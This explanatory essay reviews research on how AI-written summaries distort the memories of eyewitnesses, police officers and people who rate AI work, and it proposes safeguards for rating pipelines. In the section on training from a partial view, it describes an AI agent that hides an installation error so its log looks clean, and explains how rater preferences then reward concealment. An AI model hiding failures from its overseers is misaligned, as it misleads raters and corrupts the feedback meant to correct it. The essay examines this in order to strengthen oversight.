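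An omission this large is unlikely to make a witness forget seeing a car knock a person down, and the witness may well stop trusting the summary, but someone who has only the summary will not know that anything is missing. Smaller omissions could affect witnesses' memories more. In the research on family albums, looking at photographs of some events sometimes made related events harder to recall, and a summary that covers half of an incident might make the other half harder to recall. Researchers have not tested this with AI summaries.

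### The wrong sign, a day later

Sim and colleagues then tested how a wrong summary affects people who have seen the event. Their 331 participants watched one of the clips, came back 24 to 48 hours later, and read a summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one. They then answered 12 questions with two possible answers each. The analysis covers the 328 people who passed the attention checks.

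Among people who had read a correct summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a wrong one, which is worse than guessing. If the two groups were about the same size, the true difference is probably between 29 and 48 percentage points. The difference in the 1978 experiment was 34 points, so an AI-written summary seems to mislead people about as much as the questionnaire did.

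Nearly all participants (96.6%) remembered whether the scene took place by day or by night, so they had not simply forgotten the clip. But some of those who chose the wrong sign may have been going along with the text, as some people seem to have done in the online version of the traffic-sign experiment.

The researchers made the misleading summaries by editing AI-written ones to include a specific wrong detail. False statements were common in the 20 summaries from the first half of the study, but the most serious failing there was an omission, whereas the experiment tested a substitution. SmarterArticles is therefore only partly right to play down the editing on the grounds that the first half showed that "errors of exactly this kind are routine". The experiment shows how witnesses are affected by a plausible wrong detail in an AI record, not by the average AI record.

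As in the experiment with AI-edited photographs, the 39-point gap combines the harm from the wrong version with the help from the correct one. Whether AI summaries do more harm than good therefore depends partly on how accurate people would be without them. If 75% of people who read nothing would choose the right sign, a summary that always mentioned the sign would improve accuracy on average as long as it named the wrong sign less than about 22% of the time. If 80% would choose the right sign, the limit drops to about 9%.

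One record can also mislead several witnesses in the same direction, a risk that averages don't show. Suppose five bystanders try to remember the sign, and an investigator believes the majority. If each has an 83.6% chance of being right and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. If all five have read the same wrong summary and each has a 44.8% chance, the majority will be right only about 40% of the time. An investigator who doesn't know about the summary may take their agreement as confirmation.

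### Writing a statement with GPT

Witnesses may also use AI to help write down what they saw. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) showed 28 people a 36-second surveillance video of an indoor robbery. After a 15-minute wait, they wrote a statement with GPT's help. Some used ordinary GPT, and the others used a version that the researchers had set up to follow a standard protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses. An hour later, all the participants answered questions about the facts, their impressions of the incident and their opinion of GPT.

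People using ordinary GPT found their own ways to work with it. Some built on what they already remembered, some used it as a coach, and some asked it for details they might have missed. The last use is the most worrying, because a model that hasn't seen the video can only guess, and its guess will be plausible. In this group, the people who felt they understood the event most clearly were also the most likely to trust what GPT wrote.

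Among people who used GPT with the interview protocol, how clearly they felt they remembered the event matched their actual recall better than it did among people who used ordinary GPT. This matters because courts and police often have little to go on except how sure a witness seems. People who used ordinary GPT also judged the intruder more harshly. Each group had only about 14 people, so either difference could easily change in a larger study. No group wrote without GPT, so the experiment cannot show whether writing with GPT is worse than writing alone.

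The protocol is still sensible because the AI asks the questions and the witness supplies the facts. In the robbery-film experiment, by contrast, the GPT-4 chatbot included false information in its questions.

Bystanders may start using AI this way without much thought. *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025) presents a hypothetical in which a layperson films a short clip and has Gemini describe it for a legal form or an insurance claim. A driver who signs such a description after a collision has read an AI's version of the event, perhaps before describing it themselves.

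### Police reports drafted by software

Police reports are probably the most consequential AI-prepared records of this kind. Officers in several American states file reports that software has drafted from their body-camera audio, according to SmarterArticles. Speech-recognition software transcribes the recording, and a language model drafts the report from the transcript. The officer is then supposed to correct the draft, an arrangement often called a "human in the loop".

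*Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) describes a system that drafts police reports from automatic speech recognition transcripts. Front-line officers had widely adopted the system and liked it. In a double-blind study, experts compared 113 pairs of reports written with and without it. The reports written with it scored higher on all six measures, but the difference was reliable on only two. For terminology, they averaged 4.20, compared with 3.97 for those written without it.

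The measures included completeness, neutrality, objectivity and coherence. A report can score well on all of these and still be wrong about what happened, and good terminology may make an error harder to spot. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), an evaluation of AI on police body-camera video, similarly objects that people have judged such tools by user acceptance and time saved rather than by whether the output is true to the evidence.

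The figures from the car-accident clips do not carry over directly to these reports, because Sim and colleagues tested summaries of video, while the drafting software in use works from sound. The software may get a name wrong or attribute a sentence to the wrong person. It also can't include anything that nobody described aloud, such as a man reaching into his jacket, so the officer has to add that from memory.

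The effect on memory carries over better to police officers. An officer who reads a draft a few hours after an arrest is in much the same position as someone who reads a summary of a clip the next day. Officers know more about the event than people who watched 25 seconds of animation, and they may have to defend the report in court, so they should resist errors better. But they are often busy or stressed during an arrest, which contains many details that nobody was paying attention to. Sim and colleagues conclude that a person meant to correct the AI's mistakes may instead come to remember them. This is a reasonable prediction for details the officer barely noticed.

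If it is right, the officer's signature is weaker evidence in court than it seems. An officer may honestly tell a defence lawyer that they remember the suspect shouting a threat, even though the memory came from the draft. To find out, the lawyer needs to know what the software wrote. *From Weapons to Events* lists what anyone contesting an AI-generated claim would need: the fact that an AI generated it, the footage and the passage it rests on, the version of the model, a log of the output, and the error rates for those conditions. The police hold nearly all of this, and defendants, witnesses and complainants see only what the police disclose.

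The memory experiments give another reason to keep the AI's first draft. If the police keep only the final report, nobody can later tell which details came from the officer and which the officer accepted from the AI. An account the officer records before opening the draft would be better still, because the AI's wording could not have influenced it. That precaution follows from how the misinformation effect works, though these experiments did not test it.

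### Labels

The simplest safeguard, telling readers that an AI wrote the text, made little difference in Sim and colleagues' study. Participants who were told that the summary came from an AI accepted the wrong sign at a similar rate to those who were told it came from a person. People's trust in AI and familiarity with it made no difference either.

Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) concludes that knowing an AI wrote the text offered "zero cognitive defense", which is stronger than the result allows. If the groups were equal in size, only about 80 people read a wrong summary under each description of its authorship. With groups that small, a 10-percentage-point drop in the error rate due to the AI label could easily have gone undetected, though a large protective effect is unlikely.

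A larger study of a related question had similar results. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 people. Participants were given a misleading article written by AI, and it influenced their reasoning regardless of whether they believed an AI or a person had written it. A disclaimer that AI-generated information may be misleading had no effect. A fuller warning, designed to lower trust in AI text, did so but did not significantly reduce the article's influence.

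A correction that addressed the article's specific claims did work. The study measured reasoning rather than memory, but it makes sense that specific corrections would work better than general warnings for both. A general warning doesn't help readers decide which sentences to doubt, and most sentences in an AI record may be correct. A specific correction identifies the error, but someone has to find it first.

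### Checking for errors and going back to the footage

*Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of safeguards for police reports. Kimberley Wade and Deryn Strange, who had both worked on the balloon photographs, helped to run it. In the study, 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. They returned 24 hours later and read an AI-generated police report on the same incident, which was accurate for some and contained misinformation for others. The two safeguards were actively looking for errors in the report and watching the body-camera footage.

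The misinformation impaired people's memory and changed how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police. The safeguards reduced both effects. The journal abstract calls them "largely effective", while the team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, refers to "partial protection". Both descriptions can be accurate if the safeguards removed much of the effect but not all of it. Neither abstract gives a figure for how much remained, so it would be unwise to rely on the more optimistic wording.

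These participants first learned about the incident from a text rather than by witnessing it, which makes them more like a prosecutor or a supervising officer than the officer at the scene. Someone who has only read a summary has fewer remembered sights and sounds to check a wrong report against, so the misinformation may have misled them more easily than it would a real witness. The safeguards may also have helped them more, because footage gives someone who has only read about an incident much new information, including the right answers to some of the questions. An officer who was there would learn less from it.

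Looking for errors also catches only some kinds of error. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which deals with AI in legal drafting, separates wrong statements from omissions. A reader can check a wrong statement against a source, but nothing in the text points to an omission, so the reader can find it only by doing the work again. Spearing and Garreffa's participants had read an accurate summary the day before, so they could compare the report with it. A prosecutor who receives only the AI's version has nothing to compare it with, and checking the car-accident summaries closely would not have revealed that the collision was missing.

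Footage can reveal an omission, but only if people watch it and believe what they see. An older study with human-written reports gives some reason for doubt. *Believing is Seeing* (Jones, Crozier and Strange, 2017) tested whether false information from an officer affects what people remember of body-camera footage. CREST, a British centre for security research, describes an experiment of this kind. The footage showed an officer hitting an unarmed civilian with a baton. Participants also read the officer's report, which contained many errors, and they often gave answers that agreed with it.

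So footage protected people in one experiment but failed to protect many in another. The purpose of watching may explain the difference. People who watch footage to check a report know to look for contradictions, while people who receive a film and a report together may use the report to interpret the film. The order could also matter, since a report read last is fresher in memory at the test.

People also don't always check the footage available to them. Møller and Pierri (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, asked about 900 people to answer questions about videos, which they could watch throughout. An honest AI assistant raised accuracy by 3–7% among people who had viewed the relevant part of the video, and by 27–35% among those who had not. When the researchers replaced it with an assistant designed to give false answers, accuracy fell by up to 32%.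 The task tested search, not memory, but it shows that many people will accept an AI's false answer even when they could easily check it against the video.

The honest assistant also made people faster, by 10% with short videos and 25% with longer ones. Police forces adopt drafting software to save time, but officers lose much of that saving if they guard against errors by watching the whole recording for each draft. They could instead be required to watch only the passages behind the most serious claims, such as a threat or a use of force. That would take less time and catch many of the most important false statements, but it would miss anything important that the draft left out.

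## What the experiments predict for people who rate AI work from AI-prepared records

A police officer who trusts a mistaken summary may get one arrest wrong. Raters, who score or compare the work of AI systems, can spread a mistake much further because developers use their scores to train and test those systems. Raters can read a short answer in full, but when an AI has worked through a whole book or a log of thousands of lines, they may have to rely on an AI-written summary.

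Researchers do not seem to have tested whether errors in AI-prepared summaries distort raters' memories. The closest evidence comes from studies of witnesses, experiments on how well people remember their own choices, and one 2026 study of raters.

### How developers use ratings

In a typical task, a rater reads a request and two AI answers to it, then picks the better answer. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a number, r. In the usual version, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their numbers:

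P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If the reward model gives answers A and B equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%. Developers then train the AI to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If raters are consistently wrong about something, the reward model learns their mistake and training passes it on to the AI.

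Raters also help check finished systems. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three people compared 150 pairs of answers from a model before and after training, without knowing which was which. Two clearly favoured the same version (by 77 to 58 and 82 to 51), but the third's choices were almost evenly split (68 to 70). Because raters disagree like this, researchers often report the majority's choice.

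AI models now do some of the rating, and people check a sample of their ratings. In *From Weapons to Events*, an AI judge agreed with human labels on 96 of 100 statements about events in police video. But people had marked only 25 of the statements as unsupported, so the judge's true rate of accepting unsupported statements could be as high as one in five. Such a check also works only if the human labels are correct. If the people and the AI judge had both relied on the same faulty summary, their shared error would count as agreement.

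### Scoring a book that the rater has not read

The raters in those examples could look at the material themselves. That was harder when OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging more than 100,000 words. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) estimated that having people read the whole book would make each judgment over 50 times as expensive, so OpenAI divided the work.

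1. Software cut the book into sections, and the model summarised each one.
2. The model summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until it had one summary of the whole book.
3. At each level, raters judged a summary only against the text the model had just worked from. At the lowest level that text came from the book, but higher up it consisted of AI-written summaries.

An error in a lowest-level summary could therefore become the standard for judging the summary above it. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance. The model saw too little of the chapter to know this and summarised the request as a marriage proposal. A rater one level up who had only that summary would accept the proposal as accurate and might mark any mention of a dance as a mistake.

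The OpenAI team also had two people read each of 40 new books in full and score the final summaries. These scores were much lower than the scores for the separate steps. The researchers attributed this to errors building up from level to level. The raters at the higher levels had not needed to read the books, so this was not a failure of memory.

It is unclear how often raters in 2026 score long tasks from AI-written summaries, because developers seem to publish little about it. But people often rate AI work from an incomplete view of it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up without seeing the web pages it came from.

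### A distorted memory or a wrong belief

Suppose an AI agent repairs a company's booking site. A rater watches a recording of the work on Monday, reads an AI summary on Tuesday and then gives a score. A colleague reads only the summary. The summary says the agent tested the repair before changing the live site, but the agent tested it afterwards.

The rater may come to remember the wrong order, as witnesses do when they read a wrong account of an accident. The colleague has no memory of the session to distort, and is just misinformed. Both may give the same undeserved score. Scoring the work on Monday could have prevented the rater's error, while the colleague needs a correct summary or a look at the recording.

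False memory research is relevant to raters, but the risk is probably lower in everyday rating than in the experiments. In the car-accident experiment by Sim, Eiger and Kohno, people tried to remember a road sign from a 25-second clip they had watched a day or two earlier. Most raters know what they are looking for, and many score the work while it is still on the screen. Wrong summaries should distort raters' memories more when days pass between seeing the work and scoring it, and when the score depends on a detail they barely noticed.

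A distorted memory also may not change the score. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, a reanalysis of data from mock-jury research, compares people exposed to misinformation favouring the prosecution with people exposed to misinformation favouring the defence. The first group wrongly attributed 27% of the false items to the trial and the second group 13%, yet their judgments of the case differed by only an estimated 0.03 standard deviations. A difference of up to about 0.3 is plausible. Raters who give one overall score may likewise misremember a step without changing their opinion of the work. The error would be more likely to affect a checklist that asks about that step.

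Møller and Pierri's experiment, in which people answered questions about videos with an AI assistant's help, is a better guide for the colleague. When the assistant gave false answers, people who had watched the relevant part of the video scored 5 to 9 percentage points lower than people without an assistant. Those who had not watched it scored 29 to 32 points lower and got only about 20% of the questions right. Confidence stayed at around 4.5 out of 5 in all conditions, so asking raters how sure they are would not reveal who had been misled.

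Participants chose what to watch, and those who watched the right part may have been more careful in general, so the benefit of watching could be smaller than it appears.

### What training learns from a partial view

Lang and colleagues work out mathematically what happens when raters see only part of the work. In their model, a rater who sees a record o considers the different things, s, that could have happened, and gives each a probability B(s | o). If G(s) is the true value of what happened, the rater judges the work by its expected value:

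value to the rater = sum over s of B(s | o) × G(s)

The main example is a software installation. Suppose a working installation is worth 10 points and a failed one is worth 0. Two attempts both fail, but only one log contains an error message, because in the other attempt the AI sent the message where the user would not see it. A rater who thinks a clean log means an 80% chance of success values the attempt with the clean log at 8 points and the other at 0. Both are actually worth 0, and the rater's preference teaches the AI to produce clean logs.

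Lang and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, training favours the work that looks best to the rater, which may not be the best work. The rater in their proof already reasons sensibly from the record and remembers it perfectly, so neither better memory nor more raters who see the same record would help.

The proof applies only partly to AI-written summaries. It assumes that what the rater sees depends on what happened, and it excludes cases where an AI reports on its own results. A summary that a separate system writes from the full log comes fairly close to meeting that assumption, but the theory is less useful for summaries by the AI under review, which do not.

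Lang and colleagues also show that developers can sometimes correct for raters' partial view if they know what the raters saw and how they interpreted it. In other cases, several sets of true values would produce the same ratings, and collecting more ratings would not show which set is correct. Developers should at least store each score with the summary the rater read, because they cannot attempt any correction without that summary.

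### Defending a choice that one did not make

A record can also be wrong about the rater. Choice blindness is people's failure to notice that something presented as their choice is not what they chose. *(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which shoppers tasted two jams, chose one, and were asked to taste it again and explain their choice. On some trials the researchers secretly gave them the jam they had rejected, and two thirds did not notice.

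In a similar experiment with photographs of faces, people noticed a switch only 26% of the time. Some explained their choice by pointing to earrings that only the rejected face wore. In a later study, people who saw the same pairs again repeated their first choice 93% of the time if nobody had switched the photographs, but only 57% of the time after a switch.

Forgetting seems to be only part of the explanation. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* notes that people miss switches within minutes of choosing. They may not compare the item with their memory, because they have no reason to suspect that anyone changed it.

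Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with an ordinary rating task. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and sometimes had to explain their choice on the next page. Four times per participant, that page showed the rejected answer under a heading that labeled it as the one they had selected. Participants did not report the switch in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

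One participant chose an answer explaining how the name "morning star" passed from the planet Venus to Lucifer. The page then showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The 91% probably overstates how many people noticed nothing. A switch counted as detected only if the participant mentioned it in the written explanation, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the switches at some point. Many also seem to have had no strong preference. Participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

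More importantly, the switch came after the choice, so an ordinary rating system would already have recorded the original click correctly. The experiment shows that raters' explanations are a poor check on their choices, but not that the choices were wrong. Choice blindness would damage training data only if someone later asked raters to confirm or revise their scores from a faulty record.

Wu also reversed some of the choices used to train reward models to measure how much harm wrong labels do. Reversing 10% lowered a small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop that developers could easily miss. The average gap between that model's scores for better and worse answers halved when 16% were reversed, and a larger model's gap halved at 33%. Reversing 30% of the labels did far more harm when they came from the closest pairs than from the clearest.

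Those reversals did not depend on the content of the answers. Errors from a shared summary would probably lean in one direction, for example towards agents whose failed tests the summariser tends to leave out. A reward model can learn a consistent preference, so a small share of these errors might matter more than you would expect from Wu's percentages.

AI judges can make similar mistakes about their own choices. When Wu calmly told 15 models that they had preferred the other answer, nine corrected the claim almost every time if their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When the conversation showed only the choice, without the reasoning, one of the nine, DeepSeek-R1, accepted the false claim 52% of the time, up from 1.5%. All 15 are older models, so the rates may not apply to the best models available in late 2026.

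### When someone alters a witness's own answers

Choice blindness concerns preferences. In two experiments published in 2016, Cochran and colleagues tested whether altered records can also change memories, an effect they call memory blindness. *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory* (Cochran, 2015) gives the full method of the first experiment.

Students watched slides in which a thief steals a woman's wallet, then answered 10 questions on 15-point scales. After about 15 minutes of personality questionnaires, they reviewed their answers, three of which the researchers had moved by four points. Someone who had put the thief's height at 5 feet 10 inches might read that they had said 6 feet. After another delay, they answered all the questions again.

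The analysis covered 165 students. When they changed their answer to an altered question, they moved toward the false version 81.5% of the time. They moved about one point of the four on average, so the false record shifted their answers only partway.

The researchers told half the students that the answers under review came from another participant. The alterations had more effect on these students by one measure, but the source made no difference by another. So there is no sign that people find a false record more persuasive because they think it is their own. Cochran suggests that some students noticed that the altered answers were not theirs and resisted them.

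In the second experiment, people watched a man steal a car stereo and picked him out of a six-person line-up. Some then had to explain their choice while looking at a different face from the line-up, and more than half of them did not notice the switch. When they saw the line-up again, 54% of those who had missed the switch changed their answer, compared with 13% of those who had noticed it. People who remembered the thief well would have been more likely both to notice the switch and to keep their answer, so this difference does not prove that noticing protects memory. *Self-delivered misinformation*, a separate study, also found that people accepted altered versions of their own testimony and later remembered the event differently.

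Raters are at risk when software rewrites what they said. Suppose a rater makes rough notes on an agent's work, an AI turns them into a tidy assessment, and the rater approves it a day later. If the AI has changed "slow but correct" to "slow and partly correct", the experiments suggest that many raters would approve the change and some would then remember the work as worse than it was. This prediction is fairly well supported for small changes to judgments the rater was unsure about. Raters should find it easier to spot a reversal of something they felt strongly about.

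Raters may also lose track of which observations were theirs. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), people who came up with ideas and developed them without AI correctly remembered the source of the ideas 92% of the time. They were right only 38% of the time when an AI had supplied the ideas and they had developed them alone. Raters could therefore later mistake an assessment that began as an AI's suggestion for their own independent opinion.

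### Five raters and one wrong summary

Developers often ask several raters to score the same work and take the majority's answer. This removes many individual mistakes. But if all the raters have read the same wrong summary, they can all make the same mistake, and a majority vote won't remove it.

The car-accident experiment supplies figures for an example. People chose the right road sign 83.6% of the time after reading a correct summary and 44.8% of the time after a wrong one. Suppose raters do equally well on some yes-or-no question about an agent's work, and that 5% of summaries are wrong on that point. A single rater is then right 81.7% of the time:

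0.95 × 83.6% + 0.05 × 44.8% = 81.7%

This is less than two points below the accuracy with perfect summaries, so a developer looking at the average might conclude that the summaries do little harm.

The table gives the results for larger groups. When a shared summary is wrong, a majority of five does worse than a single rater. The last column gives the results if each rater had a separate summary, with errors unrelated to those in the others.

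| Raters | Right if the shared summary is correct | Right if it is wrong | Overall, shared summary | Overall, separate summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.6% | 44.8% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| 5 | 96.6% | 40.3% | 93.8% | 95.4% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | about 30% | 96.5% | over 99.9% |

Adding raters still helps overall, because most summaries in the example are correct. But as the number of raters grows, the majority is wrong on nearly every item with a faulty summary, and its margin is large enough to look like agreement.

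The calculation's two main assumptions are that the question has only two possible answers and that raters make their mistakes independently once they have read the summary. In practice, raters with similar training or instructions will share other mistakes, so real majorities should be less accurate than calculated.

The 5% is only an illustration. In *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?*, people rated 28.3% of AI summaries of 120 video clips as low quality, meaning that they left out key facts or seriously misrepresented the event. If 28.3% of summaries were wrong on the point in question, one rater would be right 72.6% of the time and a majority of five raters would be right 80.7% of the time. But a low-quality summary may still be right about any particular point, and a video clip differs from an agent's log.

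The two accuracies also come from people who had seen the event. Raters who know only the summary would do worse when the summary was wrong. If 20% of them answered correctly, as in the video-search experiment, and the rest all gave the same wrong answer, the majority vote of five raters would be right about 6% of the time.

### Ways to protect the scores

Raters who see the work should record their own view before they read any summary, just as police officers should before they read an AI-written draft. If a rater then wants to change the score, the disagreement with the summary shows which part of the original to check. Upturn's *The Illusion of Accuracy* recommends a similar two-step process in which police officers write a report before they watch their body-camera footage. Researchers do not seem to have tested this order with raters. The system should also lock the rater's first score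 and notes, because the memory-blindness experiments suggest that raters may not notice if someone changes them.

This does not help raters who see only the summary. In that case, developers can have someone check a random sample of summaries against the full log or recording. If 5% of summaries are wrong and the checker catches every error, a sample of 59 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. OpenAI's full readings of 40 books were a check of this kind, and they revealed a weakness that was not visible in the scores for separate steps. The readings measured the problem but did not correct the other ratings.

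Raters can also look at the original. Spearing and colleagues found that watching the footage partly protected readers of AI-written police reports, as did actively looking for errors. But Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017) found that people who saw footage still often recalled what the officer had reported, especially if they identified with the police. Raters who trust a particular AI might read its logs just as charitably. They would probably do better if they were asked a specific question, such as whether the tests came before the change, than if they were simply invited to look.

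Using different AI systems to prepare the summaries should make shared errors rarer. In the example with five raters, overall accuracy rises from 93.8% to 95.4%. This is an upper limit because it assumes that the systems' errors are unrelated, but 95% of the accident summaries from ChatGPT and Gemini left out the collision. Disagreement between summaries would still be a useful warning that one of them is wrong. Nobody seems to have tested this with raters either.

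Warnings have had some success with witnesses. In *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* (Smołka and Rubínová, 2026), 309 people watched four similar surveillance videos and later encountered false details in someone else's account. A warning afterwards made them less likely to accept those details on a recognition test. A rater who watches an agent do many similar jobs is in a similar position, so a warning that a summary was unreliable might help that rater rely on memory instead. A rater who never saw the work would have no such memory and, even with the warning, would still need the original to give a fair score.
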